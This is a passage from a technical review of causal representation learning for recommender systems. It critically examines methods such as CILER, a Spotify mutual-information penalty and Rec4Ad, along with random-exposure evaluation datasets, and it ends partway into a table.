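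Correlation can also overstate how well a model separates the true variables when they are related, as they are in this experiment. Suppose a model stores $2a+b$ and $a+2b$ instead of two tastes $a$ and $b$. If the tastes are uncorrelated, each stored number has a correlation of 0.89 with its closest taste. If the tastes have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, that rises to 0.99, although the model mixes them just as much. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) proves that the score approaches 1 for mixed representations as the true variables become more strongly correlated. CILER's lead over methods tested on the same data is still informative, but a high score would not prove that CILER had separated the variables.

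### The gate that the theorem doesn't need

CILER's code includes a gate, a set of learned weights that multiply the preferences before they reach the decoder. A penalty pushes these weights towards zero. The gate plays no part in the theorem. Wang and colleagues removed it and each of the two theoretical restrictions in turn, keeping the size of the model the same. They also tried using a single environment instead of an average, and dropping the step that infers a user's unrecorded features from past interactions. These are the recall scores on the shifted tests:

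| | Synthetic (@10) | Meituan (@50) | Yelp (@50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CILER | 0.0882 | 0.0503 | 0.1486 |
| Without the feature-dependent environment | 0.0817 | 0.0420 | 0.1355 |
| Without the polynomial mechanism | 0.0835 | 0.0415 | 0.1357 |
| Without the gate | 0.0786 | 0.0420 | 0.1398 |
| With a single environment | 0.0730 | 0.0336 | 0.1379 |
| Without inference from past interactions | 0.0767 | 0.0350 | 0.1382 |

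On the synthetic data, removing the gate lowers recall by 11%, removing the environment restriction lowers it by 7%, and removing the polynomial mechanism lowers it by 5%. But in separate tests comparing models with and without the gate across several decoder sizes, the researchers found no significant difference in recall on the synthetic data (p = 0.885), which makes the 11% drop harder to interpret. Only one of these nine tests gave a p-value below 0.05, and that was for a different measure on Yelp.

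If the gate makes no difference, then chance or one particular choice of settings can produce an 11% drop, and could also have produced the smaller drops for the two restrictions. The ablation results have no error ranges to help rule this out. If the gate does matter, then a component outside the theory contributes more on this dataset than either restriction.

The evidence for the restrictions is stronger on Yelp, where removing either one hurts performance more than removing the gate does. They could still be helping by preventing overfitting, as a gate or a length penalty does. Wang and colleagues suggest that overfitting explains why the polynomial mechanism matters so much on Meituan. A more direct test would check whether the models that recover the hidden variables best also make the best recommendations after a shift, but the paper doesn't make this comparison.

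The hidden variables don't have to be unique under the kind of shift the theorem assumes. If only the mix of user features changes, two models that agree about how customers with given features behave will make the same recommendations before and after the change. The averaging step doesn't need unique variables either, because relabelling the environments leaves the average unchanged. Uniqueness matters when the shop combines Ana's *old* purchases with her *new* income, as in the rotation example. CILER's bound on the loss doesn't cover that case because it leaves out the user's history.

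The last row of the table also suggests that interaction history matters little in some of these tests. Without inference from past interactions, CILER keeps 93% of its recall on Yelp, where the users have moved to another area. Knowing the users' current location seems to account for most of its success there, as it may have for COR.

### Disentanglement and accuracy in ordinary recommenders

Even without a guarantee of uniqueness, more disentangled recommenders might be more accurate. *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* (Dervishaj, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2025) examined this for five models. Two, β-VAE and MacridVAE, are designed to learn disentangled representations. The other three are PureSVD, a simple form of matrix factorisation, and the autoencoders MultiDAE and MultiVAE. The study used data from Amazon (CDs), MovieLens, Yelp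 and the children's section of the book site GoodReads.

Measuring disentanglement requires knowing the true factors, which no recommender dataset provides, so the researchers built substitutes from item labels. For three of the datasets, they grouped the 100 most common tags or categories into 20 clusters and assigned a user to a cluster if at least half of that user's items belonged to it. For GoodReads, they used readers' bookshelves in the same way.

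They then trained a classifier for each factor to predict it from the user's vector, and recorded how important each coordinate was to each classifier. If $P_{ij}$ is the share of coordinate $i$'s importance that goes to factor $j$, and there are $K$ factors, the coordinate's disentanglement is

$$D_i=1+\sum_{j=1}^{K}P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}.$$

With two factors, a coordinate that helps to predict only one of them scores 1. A coordinate whose importance is split 90/10 between the factors scores 0.53, and one with an even split scores 0. The overall score averages these scores, giving more weight to more important coordinates. A companion score, completeness, measures whether each factor depends on only a few coordinates.

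Dervishaj and colleagues first tried to reproduce disentanglement scores that Nema, Karatzoglou and Radlinski had published in 2021, and could not. For β-VAE on MovieLens, the original score was 0.745, but the new study reports 0.188 in one place and 0.131 in another. On GoodReads, the score fell from 0.484 to 0.105. The researchers tried other classifiers and asked for the original code, but did not receive it. Accuracy on MovieLens was within about 10% of the published results, but recall on GoodReads was up to 43% lower. They attribute the differences in accuracy to how they converted ratings into positive examples and chose the number of coordinates.

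Here are their own results, with Recall@10 first and disentanglement second:

| | Amazon CDs | MovieLens | Yelp | GoodReads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PureSVD | 0.039 / 0.264 | 0.367 / 0.157 | 0.039 / 0.299 | 0.250 / 0.122 |
| MultiDAE | 0.103 / 0.226 | 0.363 / 0.178 | 0.076 / 0.191 | 0.381 / 0.131 |
| MultiVAE | 0.109 / 0.214 | 0.366 / 0.186 | 0.073 / 0.219 | 0.377 / 0.138 |
| β-VAE | 0.076 / 0.130 | 0.338 / 0.131 | 0.060 / 0.188 | 0.334 / 0.105 |
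| MacridVAE | 0.182 / 0.202 | 0.381 / 0.121 | 0.083 / 0.221 | 0.408 / 0.159 |

MacridVAE is the most accurate model on all four datasets, but it is the most disentangled only on GoodReads and the least disentangled on MovieLens. PureSVD has the highest disentanglement on Amazon and Yelp, and the lowest recall. The researchers found no consistent, statistically significant relation between disentanglement and accuracy. This also counts against the idea, common in work on images, that disentanglement necessarily reduces accuracy.

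Some of the low scores may be due to the measure itself. Joshi and colleagues found that this type of disentanglement score can be too low when the true factors are correlated, as film genres often are. The substitute factors are also a rough guide to what causes people's choices, since a film's genre explains little about why someone watched it.

Dervishaj and colleagues found that more disentangled representations were easier to interpret, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.95. However, they calculated the disentanglement and interpretability scores from the same classifiers, and both scores improve when each classifier relies on a few coordinates that the others don't use. Some of the correlation therefore comes from how they defined the scores.

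None of the five models uses a causal graph, and the researchers split each user's interactions at random into training, validation and test sets. The study therefore tested neither causal methods nor distribution shift. In the rotation example, the two models are equally accurate until Ana's income changes, so a test on unshifted data could not show the benefit of separating her tastes correctly.

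## Removing user information from item representations

A recommender may be able to cope with new data without recovering every hidden factor. *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* (Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2026) has a narrower goal for a ranker at the music service Spotify, which is to make the ranker's description of an item reveal as little as possible about the user who saw it. The method needs only the ordinary log and adds no computation at recommendation time. But it assumes that the log records every relevant confounder, an assumption that iDCF and the deconfounder were meant to avoid.

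### How an irrelevant feature becomes a shortcut

Suppose half the bags that customers see in the shop have glossy photos, and the photo has no effect on whether anyone buys the bag. High earners buy 60% of the bags they see, and low earners buy 20%. The old system showed glossy photos mostly to high earners, who account for 90% of the views of glossy photos and 10% of the views of plain ones.

| Purchase rate | High earners | Low earners | Whole log |
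|---|---|---|---|
| Glossy photo | 60% | 20% | 56% |
| Plain photo | 60% | 20% | 24% |

Across the whole log, a glossy photo seems to more than double sales. A ranker that learns this will put bags with glossy photos above bags with plain ones for every customer, even though the photo doesn't indicate what any of them wants.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, a ranker that is also given each customer's income would learn that the photo makes no difference among people with the same income. A standard predictor learns to use the shortcut only when training is imperfect, although Felekis and colleagues write that such a predictor "will absorb" it. For example, income might affect purchases in a complicated way that takes a long time to learn, while the photo is easy to use. Real training is always imperfect to some degree, so the harm from the shortcut depends on the data and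 the model.

### The objective

The method measures how much an item's description reveals about the user with mutual information, which is

$$I(A;B)=\mathbb E\left[\ln\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}\right].$$

The mutual information between $A$ and $B$ is zero when they are unrelated and grows as one becomes more informative about the other. In the shop, the two common combinations (glossy with high income, and plain with low income) each make up 45% of views, and the other two each make up 5%. If photo and income were unrelated, each combination would make up 25%. The logarithm of the actual share divided by 25% is ln 1.8 = 0.59 for 90% of views and ln 0.2 = −1.61 for the other 10%, which averages to 0.37 nats. If we could always infer the customer's income from the photo, the mutual information would be ln 2 = 0.69 nats.

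Conditional mutual information, $I(A;B\mid C)$, is the mutual information between $A$ and $B$ among cases with the same value of $C$, averaged over the values of $C$. The photo and the purchase have positive mutual information across the whole log, but zero conditional mutual information given income.

Let $T$ be the item's features, $g(T)$ the representation that the ranker computes from them, $Z$ the user's representation and $Y$ the response. Felekis and colleagues look for the $g$ that maximises

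$$J(g)=I(g(T);Y\mid Z)-\lambda\,I(g(T);Z).$$

The first term rewards a representation for improving the prediction of the response beyond what the user's data alone allow. The second penalises it for revealing who the user is, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The ranker still receives $Z$ as a separate input, so it can use Ana's income but should not have to infer it from the photo.

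### Why the causal part beats the full item

The item's features mix a part that affects the response, $T_C$, with a part that doesn't, $T_{nC}$. The theory makes two assumptions about them:

- $Y\perp T_{nC}\mid T_C,Z$. Once we know the causal part and the user, the rest of the item tells us nothing more about the response.
- $I(T_{nC};Z\mid T_C)>0$. The non-causal part reveals something about the user that the causal part doesn't.

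The proof that $T_C$ scores higher than the full item takes three steps:

1. The chain rule splits the first term for the full item into what $T_C$ tells us about the response, $I(T_C;Y\mid Z)$, and whatever $T_{nC}$ adds to that, $I(T_{nC};Y\mid T_C,Z)$. By the first assumption $T_{nC}$ adds nothing, so the full item predicts the response no better than $T_C$ does.
2. The chain rule also splits the penalty, into $I(T_C;Z)+I(T_{nC};Z\mid T_C)$. The last part is positive by the second assumption, so the full item pays a larger penalty.
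3. Subtracting gives $J(T_C)-J(T)=\lambda\,I(T_{nC};Z\mid T_C)$, which is positive for any $\lambda$ above zero.

A more general result needs neither assumption. If $\bar G$ is a function of any representation $G$ and predicts the response as well as $G$ does given the user, then $\bar G$ scores higher than $G$ by $\lambda\,I(G;Z\mid\bar G)$, which can be zero.

This result also shows that optimizing $J$ keeps whatever predicts the response, whether or not it causes the response. Suppose the old system showed glossy photos to customers who had just been paid, and the log doesn't record paydays. The photo would then predict purchases even among customers with the same income. The first assumption would fail, and optimizing $J$ would favor a ranker that keeps the photo.

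### A worked example, and two ways to lose the causal part

The paper checks the criterion on a small linear model in which every quantity has a formula:

$$T_C=\alpha Z+\epsilon_C,\qquad T_{nC}=\beta Z+\epsilon_N,\qquad Y=\rho T_C+\delta Z+\epsilon_Y.$$

$Z$ and the three noise terms are independent normal variables with variances $\sigma_Z^2$, $\sigma_C^2$, $\sigma_N^2$ and $\sigma_Y^2$. The three pieces of $J$ are

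$$
\begin{aligned}
I(T_C;Y\mid Z)&=\tfrac12\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\rho^2\sigma_C^2}{\sigma_Y^2}\right)\\
I(T_C;Z)&=\tfrac12\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\alpha^2\sigma_Z^2}{\sigma_C^2}\right)\\
I(T_{nC};Z\mid T_C)&=\tfrac12\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\beta^2/\sigma_N^2}{1/\sigma_Z^2+\alpha^2/\sigma_C^2}\right).
\end{aligned}
$$

If $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\rho$ and all four variances are 1, these come to 0.347, 0.347 and 0.203. The value of $\delta$ doesn't matter. Here are the scores of five possible representations:

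| Representation | Information about response | Information about user | $J$ at $\lambda=0.3$ | $J$ at $\lambda=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T_C$ and $T_{nC}$ | 0.347 | 0.549 | 0.182 | −0.477 |
| $T_C$ | 0.347 | 0.347 | 0.243 | −0.173 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $T_C-0.2\,T_{nC}$ | 0.328 | 0.240 | 0.256 | −0.032 |
| $T_C-T_{nC}$ | 0.144 | 0 | 0.144 | 0.144 |

As proved, $T_C$ outperforms the full item at both strengths. But at $\lambda=1.5$ it does worse than an empty representation, because the penalty applies to everything that reveals the user, including real causes of the response. For example, a music service plays jazz mostly to jazz fans, so a track's genre reveals a lot about the listener. Genre is also why they like the track, but a strong enough penalty will remove it from the representation.

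Felekis and colleagues describe this trade-off by comparing $T_C$ with reduced versions of itself. If a reduced version contains $\Delta U$ less information about the response and $\Delta P$ less about the user, $T_C$ scores higher as long as $\lambda<\Delta U/\Delta P$. In the linear model, they reduce $T_C$ by adding random noise and find the threshold from the effect of a tiny amount. With the numbers above, that threshold is 2. However, it only applies to small amounts of noise, and deleting $T_C$ completely scores better once $\lambda$ is above 1.

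The last two rows of the table are a more serious problem for the theory, because the propositions about $T_C$ don't cover representations that use the irrelevant feature to cancel information about the user. $T_{nC}$ is a noisy measurement of $Z$, so subtracting some of it from $T_C$ leaves a representation that reveals less about the user. At $\lambda=0.3$, subtracting a fifth of $T_{nC}$ raises the score from 0.243 to 0.256. For every $\lambda$ above zero, subtracting some amount of $T_{nC}$ beats using $T_C$ alone, because subtracting a small amount $c$ cuts the penalty in proportion to $c$ but reduces information about the response only in proportion to $c^2$.

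The paper's claim that a representation with the highest score can be written as a function of $T_C$ alone is therefore false in its own example. A ranker using $T_C-0.2\,T_{nC}$ would change its predictions if only the photo changed, which the method is supposed to prevent. The method could still work well in practice, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

### Estimating the information

The two terms of $J$ can't be computed exactly for a real log, so the method replaces them with bounds. For the first term, $I(g(T);Y\mid Z)$, the lower bound is the average log-probability that the ranker gives to the recorded responses, plus a constant. Ordinary training raises this bound by improving the ranker's predictions.

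The penalty needs a critic, a small network $d(g,z)$ that scores how likely an item representation and a user are to come from the same record. One way to turn its scores into an estimate is InfoNCE, which *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) defines as

$$\mathbb E\left[\ln\frac{e^{d(g,z_1)}}{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{d(g,z_k)}}\right],$$

where $z_1$ is the user who saw the item and the other $K-1$ users are random. This is a lower bound on the mutual information. It can never exceed $\ln K$, so with few random users it can be far too low.

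NCE-CLUB is an upper bound that uses the same critic. It subtracts the critic's average score on random pairs from its average score on real pairs. The best possible critic outputs $\ln[p(z\mid g)/p(z)]$, whose average over real pairs is exactly the mutual information. Its average over random pairs is never positive, so subtracting it never lowers the result. *Factorized Contrastive Learning* (2023) proves that the mutual information lies between InfoNCE and NCE-CLUB if the critic is optimal. For the glossy photos, the true value is 0.37 nats, while InfoNCE with one random customer gives 0.18 and NCE-CLUB gives 0.88.

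Felekis and colleagues derive their training objective from the upper bound, but in their experiments they minimize the lower bound using gradient reversal, which was easier to add to Spotify's existing training system. The critic learns to match items with users. Gradient reversal flips the sign of the critic's gradient before it reaches the item representation, which therefore learns to make the critic fail, much as CDCOR's encoder does with its discriminator.

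Reducing a lower bound doesn't guarantee that the information itself falls, because the information may remain in a form the critic can't detect. Suppose half the bags with each type of photo have long handles, and we code long handles and glossy photos as +1 and the alternatives as −1. A representation could store the handle and the *product* of handle and photo. Neither number on its own is related to income, so a critic limited to linear relations would detect nothing, and InfoNCE would fall to zero. But multiplying the two numbers recovers the photo, and with it all 0.37 nats.

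The researchers therefore tracked both bounds while training the production model. The upper bound for the new model ended at no more than a fifth of the lower bound for the old one, so the true information must have fallen at least fivefold if both bounds are valid. However, a weak critic can also make the supposed upper bound too low. In the handle example, the linear critic would give zero for both bounds. Training a new, more powerful critic on the finished representation would be a stronger check. The paper recommends reducing the upper bound directly if it doesn't fall by itself.

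To choose $\lambda$, the researchers suggest increasing it from zero and keeping the largest value at which accuracy on ordinary validation data stays within some tolerance. This limits the damage, but it doesn't show whether a drop in accuracy comes from losing a shortcut or losing useful content, because either loss makes a model less accurate on data like its training data.

### Two tests with a planted shortcut

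For the first experiment, Felekis and colleagues generated 1,000 training records. Each user has ten traits. Five causal item features equal the first five traits plus noise, and five irrelevant features equal the other five plus noise. The outcome is the sum of the causal features and all the traits, plus noise whose strength they varied from 0 to 1. They repeated the experiment 2,000 times at each strength with a linear model.

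When they redrew the irrelevant features, the ordinary model's predictions changed, while the penalized model's stayed almost the same. Both models predicted the outcome about equally well. This shows that the penalty can work as designed, but the shortcut here is weak. At the highest noise level, an ordinary least-squares fit would give each irrelevant feature a weight of about 0.03 by chance, compared with 1 for each causal feature. The cancelling trick isn't possible here either, because the irrelevant features depend on different traits from the causal ones.

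The next experiment used real features with invented clicks. They came from KuaiRand, a dataset from the Kuaishou video app that includes a log of randomly shown videos. From that log the researchers took 27,285 users, 7,583 videos and about 1.2 million pairs, and generated each click with probability

$$\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(\mathrm{std}(4h_u+h_v+h_{uv})+b\big),$$

where $h_u$ depends on the user, $h_v$ on the video and $h_{uv}$ on both. The function std rescales the sum, and $b$ sets the overall click rate.

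They then gave every record a code from 1 to 16 that had no effect on the click. In the training data, the code usually matched which of 16 groups the user's $h_u$ fell into. The researchers set the strength of this link at 2 nats, out of a possible 2.77. If the groups are equally common, the code is correct about 86% of the time. The two test sets had the same users, videos and clicks, but one kept the link and the other used random codes.

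| AUC | Code linked to the user | Random code |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.7249 | 0.6914 |
| Model with the penalty | 0.7218 | 0.7212 |

The penalty worsens the score by 0.003 while the shortcut works and improves it by 0.030 once the shortcut stops working. A model that ignored the code would score the same on both test sets, since nothing else differs between them. With the penalty, the model's two scores differ by at most 0.0006, so it has almost stopped using the code.

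The researchers also ran DCCL on these data, splitting each user and video vector equally between interest and conformity. DCCL is designed to find the effects of popularity, but the code is unrelated to which videos are popular, so the comparison can't show how DCCL handles popularity bias.

Several choices in this test favour the penalty. The user's effect on clicks is the product of two non-linear functions of 24 features, which is hard to learn but can be read almost directly from the code. Because the videos were shown at random, their real features are almost unrelated to the user, so the penalty has little useful content to remove and the code has nothing to cancel. Random exposure also means that the data have none of the selection bias that motivates the method, and only the code changes.

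AUC also compares clicks across all users, so information about which users click a lot raises a model's score. But a recommender ranks videos for one user at a time, and $h_u$ is the same for all of that user's videos.

The paper's first version, from May 2026, had a more realistic KuaiRand test with real clicks and no planted code. The researchers trained on videos that Kuaishou's algorithm had chosen and tested on randomly shown ones. These are averages over 500 runs:

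| | Ordinary model | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, videos chosen by the algorithm | 0.757 | 0.751 |
| AUC, random videos | 0.645 | 0.658 |
| Recall@5, random videos | 0.291 | 0.300 |
| NDCG@5, random videos | 0.308 | 0.325 |

This is better evidence that the penalty helps with selection bias, because nobody designed the shortcut. The gain on random videos is about twice the loss on the algorithm's choices. That loss is small but real, at more than ten times its standard error over 500 runs, although the first version described the score as "unchanged". Results also vary more from run to run with the penalty, which matters to a company that trains one model and deploys it. On the algorithm's choices, the standard deviation is 0.011 with the penalty and 0.001 without it.

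### The live test at Spotify

Spotify tested the method on a system that builds personalised playlists, in an experiment with millions of users. One group got the existing ranker, and another got a version of the same size trained with the penalty. The critic's task was to match each candidate track with the listener and the listening session. The two rankers had performed about equally well on the usual offline measures. Over two weeks, the new version changed listening as follows:

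| | Change |
|---|---|
| Tracks streamed | +0.75% |
| Tracks skipped | −0.61% |
| Minutes played | +0.50% |

All three changes were significant at the 95% level. The percentages are small, but Felekis and colleagues say they are of the same order as the gain from the existing ranker, which Spotify had rebuilt from scratch to replace a mature predecessor.

Because the experiment was controlled, we can be fairly confident that the new ranker caused the extra listening, but it is much less clear why. The ranker may have stopped using irrelevant features of tracks. But an adversarial penalty also limits how closely a model can fit its training data, which often helps by itself, and it may have led the ranker to recommend a different mix of tracks, such as less familiar ones. A third group, whose ranker was trained with a different penalty of similar strength, would have helped to separate these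 explanations.

The test also can't show that the method's assumptions hold at Spotify, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can verify them on real data. For example, a listener's mood could affect both what the system plays and what the listener skips. If neither the user data nor the session data capture mood, the penalty can't remove its influence.

### Matching records that had the same outcome

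An overlapping team at Spotify had tried to find the causal part of an item by comparing records, in *Contrastive representations of high-dimensional, structured treatments* (Corcoll, Vlontzos and colleagues, 2024). Their example is a product review whose tone affects sales but whose writing style doesn't. If writers who like the company also share a style, a model may learn to use the style.

The method applies contrastive learning, which DCCL also uses, to pairs of records with the same values of the confounders $X$. It counts the two treatments as a match if the outcomes $Y$ are the same and as a mismatch if the outcomes differ. In practice, records rarely have exactly the same values, so the method sorts the values into bands and accepts pairs in the same band.

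Corcoll and colleagues prove that this recovers all of $T_C$ and nothing else, up to an invertible relabelling. This guarantee is stronger than the one $J$ provides, but it requires the outcome to be a noiseless, invertible function of $T_C$ for any given $X$, so that the outcome and $X$ together determine the whole causal part of the item. A star rating can fail this condition, and a click carries even less information. For example, Ana would give three stars to both the cheap blue bag and the expensive red one, the first for its price and the second for its colour. The method would treat the bags as a matching pair and pull their representations together, although they differ in both features that matter.

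They also offer a proof that ordinary regression on the full treatment is biased even when the log records every confounder. The proof relies on an alternative model that moves half of the confounder's effect onto the irrelevant feature and supposedly fits the data equally well. But if the irrelevant feature has any randomness of its own, this model predicts worse, and regression with enough data will not produce it. As with the glossy photos, the shortcut comes from limited data and imperfect training.

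The experiments changed only the irrelevant features and measured how far the predictions moved, which would ideally be zero. The comparison includes SIN, an earlier method for complex treatments.

| Change in prediction | Ordinary model | SIN | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Molecules | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Coat ratings | 7.42 | 5.49 | 1.47 |

On Coat, the contrastive model also had the smallest average error on undisturbed ratings, at 0.99 stars against 1.06 for the ordinary model. However, the researchers treated all 33 real coat features as causal and added eight irrelevant ones built to correlate with the users, so the test has the same limitation as the code in KuaiRand. The contrastive model's predictions still moved by 1.47 stars on a five-star scale, so it had not really learned to ignore the added features.

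### Rec4Ad: comparing two systems that choose differently

Taobao, a Chinese online marketplace, shows advertisements and ordinary recommendations in the same list. *Rec4Ad* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2023) uses this to separate users' interests from the effects of selection. It assumes that users mostly don't notice which items are advertisements, and so click on both kinds for the same reasons. But the advertising and recommendation systems choose items differently, because the advertising system also considers how much each advertiser will pay.

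Taobao selected advertisements very unevenly. The researchers divided the advertisements into 12 equal groups by how often Taobao displayed them when they were candidates. The top group's average display rate was nearly 200 times the bottom group's.

Rec4Ad adds records of ordinary recommendations to the advertising log, keeping only items that also have an advertisement. It assigns each record to one of the item's three most recent advertisements at random. The network then computes two vectors for each record:

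- The *invariant* vector should not reveal which system chose the item. A classifier tries to tell, and gradient reversal trains the vector to make it fail.
- The *confounder* vector should hold what is specific to one system. A penalty discourages correlations between its entries and those of the invariant vector.

Spotify's penalty removes user information from the item representation, while Rec4Ad removes information about which system made the choice. If both systems favour the same popular items, that shared bias doesn't help identify the system, so it can stay in the invariant vector. Gao and colleagues expect the two systems to share few confounders.

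Rec4Ad also keeps the confounder vector and uses both vectors to predict clicks, on the grounds that non-causal associations can still make predictions more accurate. KD-Debias keeps its variant part for a similar reason. Because Rec4Ad uses the confounder vector, its predictions can still depend on how the advertising system used to choose ads.

In one test of Rec4Ad, Gao and colleagues trained on 1.9 billion advertising records and 0.6 billion added ones, then evaluated on 18.9 million records of advertisements that Taobao had shown at random. Calibration error, the gap between predicted and actual click rates, matters because the predicted rates help determine which advertisements Taobao shows.

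| | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Existing type of model | 0.6778 | 0.0007 |
| Same model with the added records | 0.6724 | 0.0032 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.6618 | 0.0023 |
| Weighting with a limit on the weights | 0.6783 | 0.0015 |
| Rec4Ad | 0.6805 | 0.0002 |

The added records make the ordinary model worse, so Rec4Ad's gain can't come just from having more data. Without the classifier that hides the source, Rec4Ad's AUC drops below 0.679, so that component accounts for more than half of the improvement. The gain is larger for the quarter of advertisements that Taobao had displayed least often (0.0029) than for the quarter displayed most often (0.0016), as we would expect if the method reduces selection bias.

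The researchers say that on Taobao's data an AUC gain of 0.001 usually means about 1% more clicks per advertisement shown, so the offline gain of 0.0027 would predict an increase of about 2.7%. In a one-week live test in July 2022, with 5% of traffic for each model, Rec4Ad raised the click rate by 6.6% on the home page, more than twice that prediction, and by 3.0% on the page that customers see after a purchase. Revenue per thousand advertisements shown rose by 2.9% and 2.6%, respectively. On the home page, the click rate for rarely shown advertisements rose by 12.6%. The published results include no confidence intervals for these figures.

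## Evidence from tests with randomly shown items

Taobao could check Rec4Ad on advertisements it had shown at random. Few researchers can run such an experiment, so much of the published evidence on removing selection bias comes from four public datasets. In three of them, people responded to randomly chosen items, and in the fourth, nearly every user saw every item.

### How the four datasets came about

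Coat is the smallest dataset. According to *Multiple Robust Learning for Recommendation* (2022), 290 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, each rated 24 coats of their own choice from a stock of 300, and another 16 chosen at random.

Yahoo! R3 comes from an internet radio service. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012) explains that American listeners could join a study in August and September 2006 by clicking a link in the radio player. Of the 35,786 people who took part, the researchers mainly used data from 5,400 who had already rated at least ten songs. These listeners each rated ten songs drawn at random from 1,000. The training data are ratings of songs listeners picked themselves.

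Gao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *KuaiRec*, filled in a whole table of users and videos instead. They chose users and videos on the Kuaishou app with as few unwatched pairs as possible, then inserted the missing videos into those users' feeds over 15 days. The only gaps left are videos from accounts that a user had blocked. Gao and colleagues count a video as liked if the user's total watching time is more than twice its length, and they admit that their selection method favours popular videos. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) uses this table as the ground truth for comparing other ways of testing recommenders.

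To create the *KuaiRand* dataset, Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) changed the app's feed without telling users. Between 22 April and 8 May 2022, the app sometimes replaced one video in a recommended list with a video drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. The researchers recorded 12 kinds of response, including clicks, likes and viewing time. They started with over 200,000 users and kept the 27,285 who had seen at least ten random videos.

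| | Coat | Yahoo! R3 | KuaiRec | KuaiRand (Pure version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users in the test data | 290 | 5,400 | 1,411 | 27,285 |
| Items in the test data | 300 | 1,000 | 3,327 | 7,583 |
| Ordinary records | 6,960 | 311,704 | 12,530,806 | 1,436,609 |
| Random or complete records | 4,640 | 54,000 | 4,676,570 | 1,186,059 |
| Share of test cells filled | 5.3% | 1.0% | 99.6% | 0.6% |

These tests choose the items at random, but not the people. Yahoo's listeners volunteered, and someone who rarely opens Kuaishou is unlikely to see ten random videos in two weeks. Yahoo's random ratings also came through the study's website, whereas listeners normally rate songs in the player as they hear them. Some of the difference between the training and test ratings may therefore come from how people gave them.

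### A change in exposure, not in taste

In a random test, the shop would show Ana bags picked at random. Her income would no longer affect what she sees, but her income and tastes would stay the same. Such a test covers only the first of the four kinds of change described at the start, from logged items to all candidate items.

A test with randomly shown items is suitable for propensity weights, the deconfounder, iDCF and InvPref, which all aim to predict responses to items the old system would not have shown. It can't show whether COR or CILER would keep the right part of Ana's record after a raise. For instance, the two models in the rotation example would do equally well on any random test.

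### iDCF and its rivals

Zhang and colleagues compared iDCF with eight alternatives on three of the datasets. They trained on the ordinary records, used 30% of the random data to choose settings, and tested on the rest. These are the NDCG@5 scores, with the standard deviation over ten random starting points:

| | Coat | Yahoo! R3 | KuaiRand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 0.5524 ± 0.0144 | 0.5629 ± 0.0100 | 0.3748 ± 0.0018 |
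| Matrix factorisation with user features | 0.5529 ± 0.0101 | 0.5649 ± 0.0073 | 0.3762 ± 0.0014 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.5450 ± 0.0161 | 0.5490 ± 0.0058 | 0.3696 ± 0.0011 |
| Weighting that allows for some hidden confounding | 0.5448 ± 0.0147 | 0.5550 ± 0.0051 | 0.3690 ± 0.0016 |
| InvPref | 0.5405 ± 0.0135 | 0.5928 ± 0.0038 | 0.3778 ± 0.0020 |
| Deconfounder | 0.5509 ± 0.0093 | 0.5675 ± 0.0047 | 0.3751 ± 0.0015 |
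| Deep deconfounder with user features | 0.5373 ± 0.0066 | 0.6395 ± 0.0044 | 0.4078 ± 0.0013 |
| iDCF without the proxy | 0.5255 ± 0.0137 | 0.6410 ± 0.0029 | 0.4072 ± 0.0009 |
| iDCF | 0.5744 ± 0.0122 | 0.6455 ± 0.0023 | 0.4093 ± 0.0004 |

iDCF comes first on all three datasets, and Zhang and colleagues report that its leads are statistically significant. The spread covers only the randomness of training, though. Every run used the same people, so it doesn't tell us how the scores would change with another 290 coat raters.

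The last two rows come closest to a test of identifiability. A theorem supports the full method, iDCF, but not the version without the proxy. That version still achieves about 95% of iDCF's improvement over matrix factorisation on Yahoo! R3 and 94% on KuaiRand, or 82% and 88% by Recall@5. So most of the gain on these two larger datasets doesn't depend on having an identifiable confounder.

iDCF's advantage probably comes from making better use of the exposure records. The original deconfounder also uses them, but it reduces them to one expected exposure for each user and item, and it barely improves on matrix factorisation. iDCF infers several hidden numbers per user and gives every item its own coefficients for them. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to the neural network's ability to capture non-linear patterns. On Yahoo! R3 there may be a simpler reason. The "exposures" in that dataset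 are songs that listeners chose to rate, and people tend to choose songs they expect to like, so a model that learns from those choices may simply be learning more about taste.

On Coat, the proxy lifts iDCF from 0.027 below matrix factorisation to 0.022 above it. This seems to be better evidence for identification, but the theorem assumes that the shop knows the data distribution exactly, and Coat has only 290 users. An exposure model can easily fit noise with so few users, and the proxy may help by giving it a sensible starting guess for each one. The features alone aren't enough, since the deep deconfounder uses them and still does worse than matrix factorisation. Testing iDCF with proxies shuffled between users would help show whether it needs the information in them or just a more constrained model.

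InvPref beats matrix factorisation clearly on Yahoo! R3 and slightly on KuaiRand, but loses to it on Coat. This pattern isn't settled, because Song, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested a method they call INV, whose description matches InvPref, and it scored 0.639 on Coat against 0.603 for matrix factorisation. Their paper, *CDR*, is about doubly robust estimation and is unrelated to the CDR method described earlier. As in the comparison above, they counted ratings of four and five stars as positive, but they used 10% of the random data for tuning instead of 30%.

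### The top five of ten

Recall@5 measured on random data is not directly comparable with Recall@5 from an ordinary test, because the model ranks a much shorter list. On Yahoo! R3, the model usually ranks only the ten randomly chosen songs that each listener rated, so a random order would put about half of the liked songs in the top five.

Suppose a listener likes a song that the model would place 100th out of all 1,000. If that song is among the ten random ones, each of the other nine has about a 10% chance of ranking above it. The song misses the top five only if at least five of the nine do so, which happens less than once in a thousand times. The same calculation gives these chances for other positions:

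| Position among all 1,000 songs | Chance of a top-five place among ten | Chance of first place among ten |
|---|---|---|
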